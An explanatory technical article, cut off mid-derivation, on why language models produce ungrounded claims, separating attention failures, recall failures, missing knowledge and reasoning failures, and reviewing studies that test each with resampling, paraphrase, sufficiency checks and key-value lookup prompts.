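# Why language models state ungrounded claims: telling attention failures from missing knowledge and weak reasoning

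## What an ungrounded claim is and how it could arise

A large language model is a program that takes a prompt, such as a question or a document, and produces the words that are likely to come next. Much of what it produces is accurate, but some has no basis in the prompt or in anything the model learned during training, and is written as fluently as the rest. Invented citations are the best-known example.

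An *ungrounded claim* is a statement that its source does not support, whether or not the statement is true. The *source* is whatever the claim should rest on. A summary should rest on the supplied text, an answer to a question that comes with no text should rest on a fact the model learned in training, and the last line of a calculation should rest on the lines before it.

A model could make such a claim because it had the relevant information and did not use it, because it never had the information, or because it used the information and drew the wrong inference. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Supplying a document fixes missing knowledge but does little for a model that already had the answer in its prompt.

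### Grounded and true

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a workable test of support. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". Statements the reader can infer from the source also count as supported. In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month his first solo album came out (November 1968). It does not give his age at the time, but "he was 25" passes the test because the reader only has to subtract.

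Whether a claim is grounded does not depend on whether it is true. If the paragraph had misprinted the birth year as 1940, the claim that Harrison was 28 would be grounded but false. A claim can also be true but ungrounded. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model-written news summary that dated a London mayoral election to 2016. The year was right, but the article never mentioned it. Correct additions like this were rare among the systems of the time (human judges found over 90% of the added material to be wrong), but a check against the facts alone will miss them.

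A conclusion can follow correctly from an earlier claim that is ungrounded. For example, if a model invents a birth year and then subtracts correctly to get an age, the fault lies in the year, not the age. A response can also fail by leaving out necessary information. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as grounded only if it also uses all the necessary knowledge in the context. Omission is a real problem, but it is separate from ungrounded claims because an omission is not a claim.

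### The word "hallucination"

Most of the literature calls these errors hallucinations. The word first meant machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. It then came to cover errors in summaries, and later factual errors in general, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2026).

Researchers usually classify hallucinations by what they contradict. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates *faithfulness* errors, which conflict with the prompt or with the response itself, from *factuality* errors, which conflict with real-world facts. A summary contains a faithfulness error if it traces the Nile to mountain ranges when the supplied text traces it to the Great Lakes region of central Africa. Crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone is a factuality error. An older distinction,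 from Maynez and colleagues, applies only when the model is given a source text. *Intrinsic* hallucinations misrepresent that text, and *extrinsic* ones add material that is not in it.

These categories don't identify the cause of an error. A model could make the Edison error because it never stored Alexander Graham Bell's role, or because it stored the role but failed to retrieve it.

The label a claim gets also depends on which source it is checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt containing the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, followed by a question about where he lives. The model's answer is that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would mark this answer as a hallucination, while one who works on general questions would mark it as correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation state what counts as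 the reference, which parts of it the model has access to, and which source takes priority when two conflict.

Definitions also differ in breadth. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve "hallucination" for confident incorrect answers. They audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it that way. On their definition, the "2016" in the election summary is not a hallucination. Liu and colleagues require a claim to be false according to the chosen reference, so they label an addition that nobody can check "unknown". The "2016" and the uncheckable addition are both ungrounded claims, which is the main reason to prefer that term, even though it is clumsier.

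### From prompt to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its output depends on its weights and its prompt. The *weights* are numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every user. They store any facts the model has learned, which researchers call *parametric knowledge*. The *prompt* contains the instructions, the documents and the question. The text the model has written so far is also input for the next token, so the model can use its own earlier steps as a source.

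For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared communication channel between components. *Attention layers* bring in information from the current and earlier positions, while *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers* process each position separately. A name on page one can therefore influence an answer on page thirty only if attention layers have carried information about it to later positions.

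After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix and obtains one score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$,

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The program either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The same step produces copied, remembered and invented names, and a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone.

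Researchers train *probes*, small classifiers that predict some property from the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through it as it runs). Belinkov (2021) reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers*. A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, activations can contain information that later layers never use.

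*Activation patching* tests whether an activation affects a model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a version in which the experimenter saves activations from one run and uses them to overwrite the matching ones in another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If putting an activation from the first run into the second shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, the activation carried enough information to change the answer.

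Studies of detectors mostly report *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a detector of ungrounded claims, this is the chance that a random ungrounded claim gets a higher score than a random grounded one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

### The three explanations

In an *attention failure*, the model does not use relevant information when it writes the claim, even though that information is available in the prompt or in the weights. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) constructs very simple cases. The prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after hundreds of tokens of filler, sets KEY2 to "banana". More filler follows, then a request for the value of KEY1. A model that answers "banana" is wrong even though the correct value is in its prompt.

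They also turn "present but not used" into a quantity. Let $V$ be the correct value, $H$ the model's internal state just before it answers, and $Y$ its choice among the candidate answers. The mutual information $I(V;H)$ measures how far the internal state narrows down the correct value, and $I(V;Y)$ measures how far the answer does. Their routing efficiency is the ratio

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)},$$

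which lies between 0 and 1, because the answer cannot contain more about the value than the state that produced it. A low ratio together with a large $I(V;H)$ is an attention failure in numbers.

A model can also fail to use facts stored in its weights, a form of attention failure called *recall failure*. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played its first gig, but fails when asked which band played its first gig there.

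*Missing knowledge* means that the needed fact is neither in the prompt nor in the weights. For example, if a model's training data ended in early 2023, its weights can't contain the fact that Jon Fosse won the Nobel Prize in Literature that October. If a user asks who won that year's prize without supplying any documents, the model may still name Haruki Murakami, the wrong answer in an example that Liu and colleagues use.

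Missing knowledge is hard to distinguish from recall failure by looking only at a model's answers. Kim and colleagues concede that questioning alone cannot verify whether a model has stored a fact. They count a fact as accessible if some rewording of the question brings it out. If the model gets the fact wrong under every rewording, they classify the error as confabulation, a category that includes both facts the model never stored and facts it stored but cannot reach.

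In a *reasoning failure*, the model uses the relevant facts but combines or compares them wrongly. Huang and colleagues give a clear example, in which a solution correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

Other cases could be either attention failures or reasoning failures. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The paper treats this error as faulty inference. It argues that training text links short distances to walking so often that this association outweighs the rarer consideration that the car has to be there. Whether that is right depends on whether the words "car wash" affected the answer, which one could test by replacing them with "bakery" and comparing the logits for driving. If the logit is no higher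 with "car wash", the model did not use the fact that the destination was a car wash, and this was an attention failure. If the logit is higher but still too low for the model to recommend driving, the model used the fact but gave it too little weight, which is a reasoning failure.

### Two senses of "attention"

A model computes its *attention weights* afresh for every text, unlike the trained weights that hold its knowledge. Inside an attention layer, the model derives a query, a key and a value vector for each position. To update position $i$, it compares that position's query with the keys of the current and earlier positions, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The layer then uses these weights to mix the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. Queries and keys therefore determine where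 information comes from, and values determine what information moves, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains.

An attention failure, by contrast, is a failure of attention in the everyday sense, where information was available but made no difference to the claim. Attention weights alone are not enough to show whether this happened. A layer can put most of its weight on the right line and copy something useless from it, or copy the right name only for later layers to override it. Conversely, the final position may put almost no weight on the line because an earlier layer already copied the relevant information to a nearer position. In a recall failure, the prompt may contain no relevant line to put weight on.

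Authors do not always keep the senses of "attention" separate. Hu and colleagues write that a model "attends to" the distance in the car-wash question, although they observe only its answer. Karim and colleagues define available and used information without reference to attention weights, although their paper's title may suggest otherwise.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different results when an investigator changes the prompt. The entries in this table follow from the definitions and are not findings. "Removed" means that only the supporting text is taken out. Karim and colleagues keep the line and its punctuation but replace the value with a placeholder, so that a change in the answer reflects the lost evidence and not a new layout.

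| Explanation | Evidence restated next to the question | Evidence removed | Fact asked for alone | Longer reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention failure (evidence in the prompt) | Error mostly disappears | Answer hardly changes | Correct, if the evidence comes with the question | Helps if the steps copy out the evidence |
| Recall failure (fact in the weights) | Nothing to restate; supplying the fact cures the error | Nothing to remove | Correct in some wordings, wrong in others | Often helps |
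| Missing knowledge | Nothing to restate; supplying the fact cures the error | Nothing to remove | Wrong in every wording | No help, unless other stored facts imply the answer |
| Reasoning failure | Little change | Answer changes, or the model abstains | Correct for each fact | Often helps |

No single column is enough for a diagnosis. Supplying the fact fixes both recall failure and missing knowledge, so it can't distinguish them. Longer reasoning is an even poorer guide because it also helps models retrieve facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but did not reliably produce without it. Restating the evidence makes it more prominent as well as closer, so it might also help a model that was already using the fact but giving it too little influence, as may be the case with the car wash. The removal column best separates attention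 failure from reasoning failure, provided that the model was not guessing.

Errors from guessing can look like those in any row of the table. A model guesses when it gives a plausible answer with little basis, although it could have abstained (declined to answer, or said that the information was not available). Guessing adds to the explanation from missing knowledge, which accounts for why a model cannot answer correctly but not for why it answers at all. One possible reason it answers is training that gives no credit for "I don't know". Liu and colleagues classify such errors separately because a model may contain signs of its own uncertainty and still have learned to sound sure.

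A lucky guess can make missing knowledge look like a different kind of failure. A model that guesses between two physicists is right half the time, so it can appear to know the fact, and a later mistake with that fact then looks like bad reasoning. Rewording the question gives the model more chances to guess correctly. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, ten independent tries will produce at least one correct answer about 40% of the time, and the original error then looks like a recall failure. Calderon and colleagues guard against this by sampling eight responses to each question and requiring more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly would almost never meet that requirement.

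Removing the evidence can mislead investigators in a similar way. A model that was guessing from the start gives much the same answer with or without the text, just as a model that ignored the text would. Investigators therefore need to know how often the model answers correctly without the evidence, a rate that Karim and colleagues define as a baseline. However, they replace the evidence with a placeholder that makes the gap obvious, and they acknowledge that this usually pushes models towards abstaining. The baseline may therefore be lower than the rate at which the same model would guess correctly if the prompt gave no sign that anything was missing.

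## Testing whether the model lacks the knowledge

The simplest test for missing knowledge is to ask for the fact alone. Suppose a model writes a long biography of a chemist and names the wrong university. The investigator opens a new conversation and asks only where the chemist studied, several times and in several wordings. If the model names the right university almost every time, missing knowledge does not explain the error. If it never does, the fact may be absent from the weights, or the questions may have failed to bring it out.

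Asking a question once is not enough to show whether a model knows the answer, because models usually pick their words partly at random and a single answer may be right or wrong by chance. Studies of reasoning errors rely on the same comparison, as TrapQA does with its paired fact checks.

### Six right answers out of six

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) automated this comparison in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, using a sampling step from earlier work on fine-tuning. They tested three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on 30,000 questions from each of two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

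Each model answered every question six times. One answer used *greedy* decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The other five were sampled at a *temperature* of 0.5, which favours likely tokens more strongly than the standard value of 1 does. A fact counted as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was. Simhi and colleagues left out the rest, about 5% of questions in a trial on TriviaQA.

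They then asked the same model the known questions again in four altered prompts and took one greedy answer each time. The table shows the share of known facts the models now got wrong, as a range across the three models.

| What the altered prompt contained | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| A request for accurate answers | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| A request for help in the voice of a character, such as a bartender | 4–6% | 9–13% |
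| A story about two students taking a hard test, with typing errors | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Three example questions with false answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

False examples led to the most errors, but the model also made errors when the prompt asked for accuracy. For example, Llama correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the original test, then changed its answer to the Arctic fox when asked to be accurate. The original prompt included three worked examples and the accuracy prompt only one, so this doesn't show that asking for accuracy causes errors. When Simhi and colleagues varied the set-up of the six-answer test, prompts without examples agreed least with the others (about 80%, compared with an average above 92%), so the number of examples may account for some of the errors.

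The errors also differed from model to model. Of the facts that two models both knew but at least one got wrong under the altered prompts, at most 36% were facts that both got wrong. An investigator therefore has to run the test on the model that made the original error.

To test whether the known/unknown labels were useful, Simhi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts but only 0.8–3.2% of those on unknown facts. The contrast is good evidence that the labels separate different kinds of error, but weaker evidence that the request for accuracy itself corrected them. When the prompt already asked for accuracy, a second request still corrected 17–34% of the errors on known facts, which suggests that almost any change to the prompt gives the model another chance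 to recall a fact it knows. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would show how much the request contributed.

### Partial knowledge

Six right answers show that a model can produce a fact, but not that it does so reliably. If it recalls a fact with probability 0.9 on each try, the chance of passing is

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53.$$

This treats all six answers as random draws, but the greedy answer isn't random. If it is right, the chance rises to $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

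The low temperature makes the test even easier to pass. At 0.5, the softmax squares the odds between two tokens, so an answer that is three times as likely as its only rival at the standard temperature is nine times as likely in the test. In this simple case, a fact that the model would ordinarily get wrong a quarter of the time has a better than even chance of counting as known.

The 5% of questions that fell in between allow a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. Suppose they were all facts that a model recalls 90% of the time. About 41% of such facts would fail the test and 59% would pass. If the 5% are the ones that failed, the ones that passed would make up about 7% of all the questions. That is more than enough to account for the 4–6% error rates on TriviaQA under the three milder prompts. Some of the "errors despite knowledge" may therefore be errors on facts that the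 model recalls unreliably.

The unknown group has a similar problem. A model that produces the right answer one time in ten will get all five samples wrong 59% of the time, and its greedy answer will normally be wrong too. This may be why asking the model to be accurate corrected its answers on a few "unknown" facts, although Simhi and colleagues attribute these cases to mislabelling. More importantly, six wrong answers to the same question don't show that a fact is absent from the weights, since a different question might have produced the right answer.

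Scoring is another source of error. The models could write only five tokens, and an answer counted as right only if it contained the expected string, so correct answers that were worded differently or came after a preamble counted as failures.

### Errors made with high certainty

If partial knowledge explained all of these errors, we would expect the models to be unsure when they made them. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this in a follow-up, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They used the same six-answer test, then asked the known questions in two altered prompts: the story about the students, and a message from a child who wants help with a school project. They tested the three earlier models, along with versions of them trained to follow instructions and the larger Gemma-2-27B.

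They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the runner-up's
- *semantic entropy*, for which the model answers the same question several times, a program groups the answers by meaning, and a low score indicates that most of the probability falls on one meaning

For each measure, the threshold was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones in samples of equal size. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the threshold. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one above 0.9.

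The percentages depend on where the threshold falls, and any threshold will leave some errors on the wrong side unless right and wrong answers separate completely. A better sign that the confident errors are not noise is that they recur. Measured by first-token probability, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 18–36%, compared with 3–13% for random sets of errors of the same size. ("Overlap" here means the errors common to both prompts as a share of those in either.)

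A near tie between two answers can't explain an error made with a certainty of 0.9. But the certainty scores come from the altered prompts, so they show how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer there and are only weak evidence of how firmly it had stored the right one. Testing that would require knowing how far ahead the right answer was in the original prompt.

Simhi and colleagues also stopped counting answers as errors if they were synonyms of the correct answer, differed from it slightly in spelling, or were otherwise doubtful. These strict rules removed 10–45% of the apparent errors, mostly from instruction-trained models. The 2024 study didn't include any such models, but its error rates are probably somewhat too high for the same reason.

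### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

The six-answer test can't distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it can't retrieve. Calderon and colleagues address this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by giving the model far more help than a plain question does. They reason that if a model has stored a sentence from Wikipedia, it should be able to finish that sentence when given the preceding text.

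WikiProfile is a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed in Glasgow in 1985. The model receives the opening of the band's article, which lists three founding members and is cut off just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model continues the text in one task, and in another it reads the same passage and answers a question about the bassist's name.

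The model gives eight responses to each task or question, and passes if more than half of the gradable ones are correct. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model passes either of the two tasks with the passage. It counts as *known* only if the model passes all four questions without the passage. Two of these ask for the bassist, and two ask the reverse, which band he helped to form. The models had to do the encoding tasks without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer), so that they could not work out the answer from other facts.

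The table shows the results for five of the 13 models, as percentages of facts.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | Known only with thinking | Known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

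The rows add up to slightly less than 100 because the table omits facts that a model had not encoded but got right with thinking. The strongest models in the study, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts even though they had encoded them. The smallest model had not encoded most of the facts.

These figures apply to Wikipedia, which developers probably include in almost every model's training data. They are weak evidence about facts from a company's internal documents or an obscure journal. The passage may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues screened out answers that looked guessable.

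A fact also counts as "known" only if the model passes all four questions. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66% of them, which is close to GPT-5's results. Many of the "lost keys" are therefore facts that the model can produce when asked in a different way. The larger models failed in both directions on only 15–30% of the facts that did not count as known without thinking.

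### Rare facts and reversed questions

A fact's popularity affected recall much more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that a strong model never stored the fact.

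Recall also depended on the direction of the question. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the order was reversed. This gap mostly vanished when the models were given four possible answers to choose from, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions but could not always recall it. Earlier researchers, who called the gap the *reversal curse*, often took it to mean that models learn an association in only one direction.

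That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If the options are four bands, a model can check whether Bobby Paterson was the bassist of each one, which only requires the association in its original direction, from band to bassist. The multiple-choice result does show that the fact is in the weights in some usable form, which is enough to rule out missing knowledge.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether rephrasing questions in more natural language changed overall success rates. They ran 104 statistical comparisons and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. But a rewording could correct fifty answers and spoil fifty others without changing the overall rate, so an investigator with one wrong answer to explain should still try several wordings.

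### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before they answer, thinking has a recovery rate of 40–65% for encoded facts, far above the rate for facts that were not encoded. It is less obvious why thinking should help with a bassist's name than with a puzzle, since there is nothing to work out. For facts that were not encoded, the paper's main text gives a recovery rate of 5–20%, while a figure caption gives 5–15%. The wider range fits the paper's results, which work out at about 4–19%. The strongest models' rates for these facts are based on few cases, as Gemini-3-Pro had failed to encode only about 40 facts.

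Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. It might make the answers more varied, so that one of them happens to be right. It might also let the model infer the fact from others, or help it retrieve what it has stored. Variety alone can't explain the results for models trained to think, because those models became more consistent as well as more accurate. The Gemma3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently.

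Inference is harder to rule out. A model that never stored a fact about an obscure band probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it, so inference, like retrieval, would work better for encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this but favour retrieval as the explanation because their questions don't require a chain of reasoning.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined how reasoning helps by switching it on and off in the same models and asking each question up to 100 times. Reasoning made it more likely that at least one answer was right, and in some cases nearly doubled that chance. Questions labelled as complex benefited no more than simple ones, though there were too few complex questions for a firm conclusion.

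One experiment tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the more formulaic EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not fully explain the gain. The extra tokens gave the model more computation before answering. More filler helped only up to a point (about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA-Verified), and no amount helped as much as real reasoning.

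The rest of the benefit came largely from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with its reasoning switched off. The list helped more than meaningless text of similar length. In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly, but named him correctly after seeing a list of the first nine.

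Recalled facts can also mislead. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts recalled during reasoning with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more errors at every stage. A smaller gap remained when they compared different attempts at the same question, but this doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

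An investigator should run the test both with and without thinking. If the model consistently gets the fact right with thinking but not without it, the likely explanation is a recall failure. A single success in 100 attempts is much weaker evidence, because thinking can also widen the range of guesses.

### What one correct answer proves

Kim and colleagues use the most lenient standard of all, counting a fact as accessible if any rewording of the question brings it out. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using up to 30 paraphrases of each question and varying the instructions and sampling settings. With ten variations of each question and instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were corrected in at least one variation, and 36% persisted in all of them. In the remaining 2%, the model expressed uncertainty at least once but never answered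 correctly.

When an added instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of correctable errors stayed almost the same, at 64%. Persistent errors fell to 4%, and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the persistent errors had therefore been guesses, and the model could express doubt instead when allowed to.

Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30. More variations can still turn a persistent error into a correctable one, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of persistent errors as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible.

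They also checked that the paraphrases did not give the answer away. On average, a paraphrase made the correct answer no more probable than the original question did. This rules out hints, but not the lucky guesses that extra wordings allow. If each guess is right with probability $g$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-g)^n.$$

For a question with ten plausible answers, such as the year of an event in a known decade, the chance $g$ of guessing correctly is about 0.1. A model that is only guessing will give at least one correct answer 65% of the time in ten tries and 96% of the time in thirty. For the name of an obscure bassist, $g$ might be 0.001, and ten guesses will include the correct name only 1% of the time. One correct answer is therefore strong evidence that the model has stored the bassist's name, but almost no evidence that it has stored the year.

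Kim and colleagues found further evidence that their labels are useful by running existing correction methods that saw only the original question. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the correctable errors they flagged and 3.9% of the persistent ones. Luck could also produce some of this difference, since a question that is easy to guess is more likely to come out right both under a paraphrase and after a correction. Methods that supplied outside information did better on the persistent errors they flagged but corrected only about 20% of them. If the model lacked the facts, supplying them should have worked far more often, so perhaps the added material did not contain the right facts.

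Repeating the question in the wording that produced the correct answer is an easy safeguard against random guesses, but it does not detect habitual guesses. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the birthplace of any French painter it has no information about, it will be right every time for painters born there, however the question is worded. To detect this, the investigator can ask about similar painters who were born elsewhere.

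## Testing whether evidence in the prompt was available but unused

When a prompt includes a document, asking the model for the fact without the document does not explain an error, because the answer should come from the document whether or not the model already knows it. The model may have ignored a sentence that contained the answer, but systems that search a collection and paste the results into the prompt often supply text that is on topic but doesn't answer the question. An investigator has to rule this out before concluding that the model ignored evidence.

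### Whether the text contains the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text *sufficient* for a question if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer. A reader may combine facts from the text but may not add missing links. For the question of where Bob was born, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient. The text would be sufficient if it also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Sufficiency can be checked without knowing the correct answer, and a text that contains a wrong answer still counts as sufficient, just as a claim can be grounded but false.

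A language model can check whether the prompt contained the evidence needed to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 81% for searching the text for the known correct answer.

Joren and colleagues used this check to sort models' answers to three sets of questions. In one set, Musique, the text was insufficient to answer 55% of the questions. The strongest models still got 35–62% of questions right when the text was insufficient. The researchers believe the models knew most of these answers from training. Some of the rest were lucky guesses on yes/no questions. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model used the text.

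Supplying text also made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without a text and 52% with one, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining every question to declining 19%. Part of this drop is desirable because the text often contained the answer, but all the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where it did not.

If a text contains enough information to answer a question, a wrong answer may be an attention failure, but confirming this requires further testing. Joren and colleagues examined such cases and found that some involved conflicts between the text and the answer key. In others, the model had failed to combine facts correctly, which is a reasoning failure. The researchers could not determine the cause in a substantial number of cases.

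### A lookup with nothing to work out

The apple-and-banana prompts of Karim and colleagues avoid these complications, because the model only has to copy the answer:

```
KEY1 = [apple]
(256 tokens of filler)
KEY2 = [banana]
(256 tokens of filler)
What is KEY1?
KEY1 = [
```

The correct next token is "apple", but "banana" is closer to the question, and the filler in the main experiments repeats it another twelve times. In a harder task, the prompt assigns "alpha", "beta" and "gamma" to the same key in turn, and the correct answer is the first value. Karim and colleagues score each prompt against about 50 single-token candidate answers, so a random pick is right about 2% of the time.

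The model can fail by giving no candidate at all, for example a punctuation mark or a hedging phrase, or by giving the wrong candidate. Two margins between logits tell these errors apart. If $C$ is the list of candidates, $V$ the correct value and $z$ a token's logit,

$$\text{GateGap} = \max_{v \in C} z_v - \max_{x \notin C} z_x, \qquad \text{ValueGap} = z_V - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq V} z_v.$$

Suppose the logits are 11 for "apple", 13 for "banana" and 12 for a closing bracket. GateGap is 13 − 12 = 1, so the model gives a candidate. ValueGap is 11 − 13 = −2, so it gives the wrong one. If the bracket's logit were 14, GateGap would be −1 and the error would count as "no candidate", even though "banana" would still have a higher logit than "apple".

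A model that gives no candidate answer may have identified the right value and failed only to follow the required format. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) describes similar failures with real documents. In response to some long prompts, Claude 3 Sonnet refused on copyright grounds and DBRX summarised the text instead of answering. Neither response is evidence that the model overlooked the relevant passage.

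Karim and colleagues report that wrong-candidate errors dominate on hard tasks. Their full results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, show how much this depends on the filler. All figures are percentages.

| Task and filler | Filler tokens | Model correct | Right value is the top candidate | Errors that name a wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, filler repeats the competitor | 256 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 65 |
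| Two keys, filler repeats the competitor | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Two keys, filler is one repeated token | 256 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 21 |
| Two keys, filler is one repeated token | 1,024 | 0 | 24.9 | 0 |
| One key, filler repeats another value | 256 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 1 |

Wrong candidates dominate only in the first two rows, which have a second key and filler that keeps repeating its value. In the last row, the right value ranks above every other candidate on 91% of prompts, but the model usually outputs something that isn't one of the candidates. Judging that model by its 24% accuracy would greatly overstate how often it failed to find the evidence.

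### How much information the answer uses

Routing efficiency compares the information used in the answer with the information available in the model's internal state. Karim and colleagues measure both in nats, natural-log units of about 1.44 bits each. Identifying one of 50 equally likely values takes ln 50, or about 3.91 nats.

A model that always answers correctly uses all 3.91 nats. If it sometimes errs, its answer leaves two things uncertain: whether the answer is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other 49 values is correct. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, subtracts the most that each of these could amount to. For $M$ candidates and an error rate $\varepsilon$,

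$$I_{\text{used}} \geq \ln M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1),$$

where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B's top candidate was correct on 25.5% of prompts, so the error rate was 0.745. The bound is then

$$3.912 - 0.568 - 2.899 \approx 0.445,$$

which Karim and colleagues give as 0.45. The model's choices contained at least 11% of the information needed to identify the value.

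Karim and colleagues write that high error implies low used information, but the inequality only sets a minimum for it. A model that answered "banana" whenever the value was "apple", and "apple" whenever it was "banana", would always be wrong, yet its answers would identify the value perfectly. The minimum equals the true amount only if the error rate is the same for every answer and all the wrong values are equally likely. These conditions may roughly hold here if most errors name the competitor and the experimenters choose it at random. To check directly, the experimenters could tabulate the model's answers against the correct values and compute the used information from the table.

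### What the model would answer without the evidence

The amount of evidence a model needs depends on what it would answer without any. As a baseline, Karim and colleagues hide the value behind a placeholder and measure how often the model still answers "apple". They call this rate the *pseudo-prior*. It can be well below chance, because a model with a strong bias towards recent values will nearly always answer "banana".

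To raise the probability of the right answer from a pseudo-prior $q$ to $p$, the evidence has to supply at least

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

nats. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their example goes from 5% to 90%:

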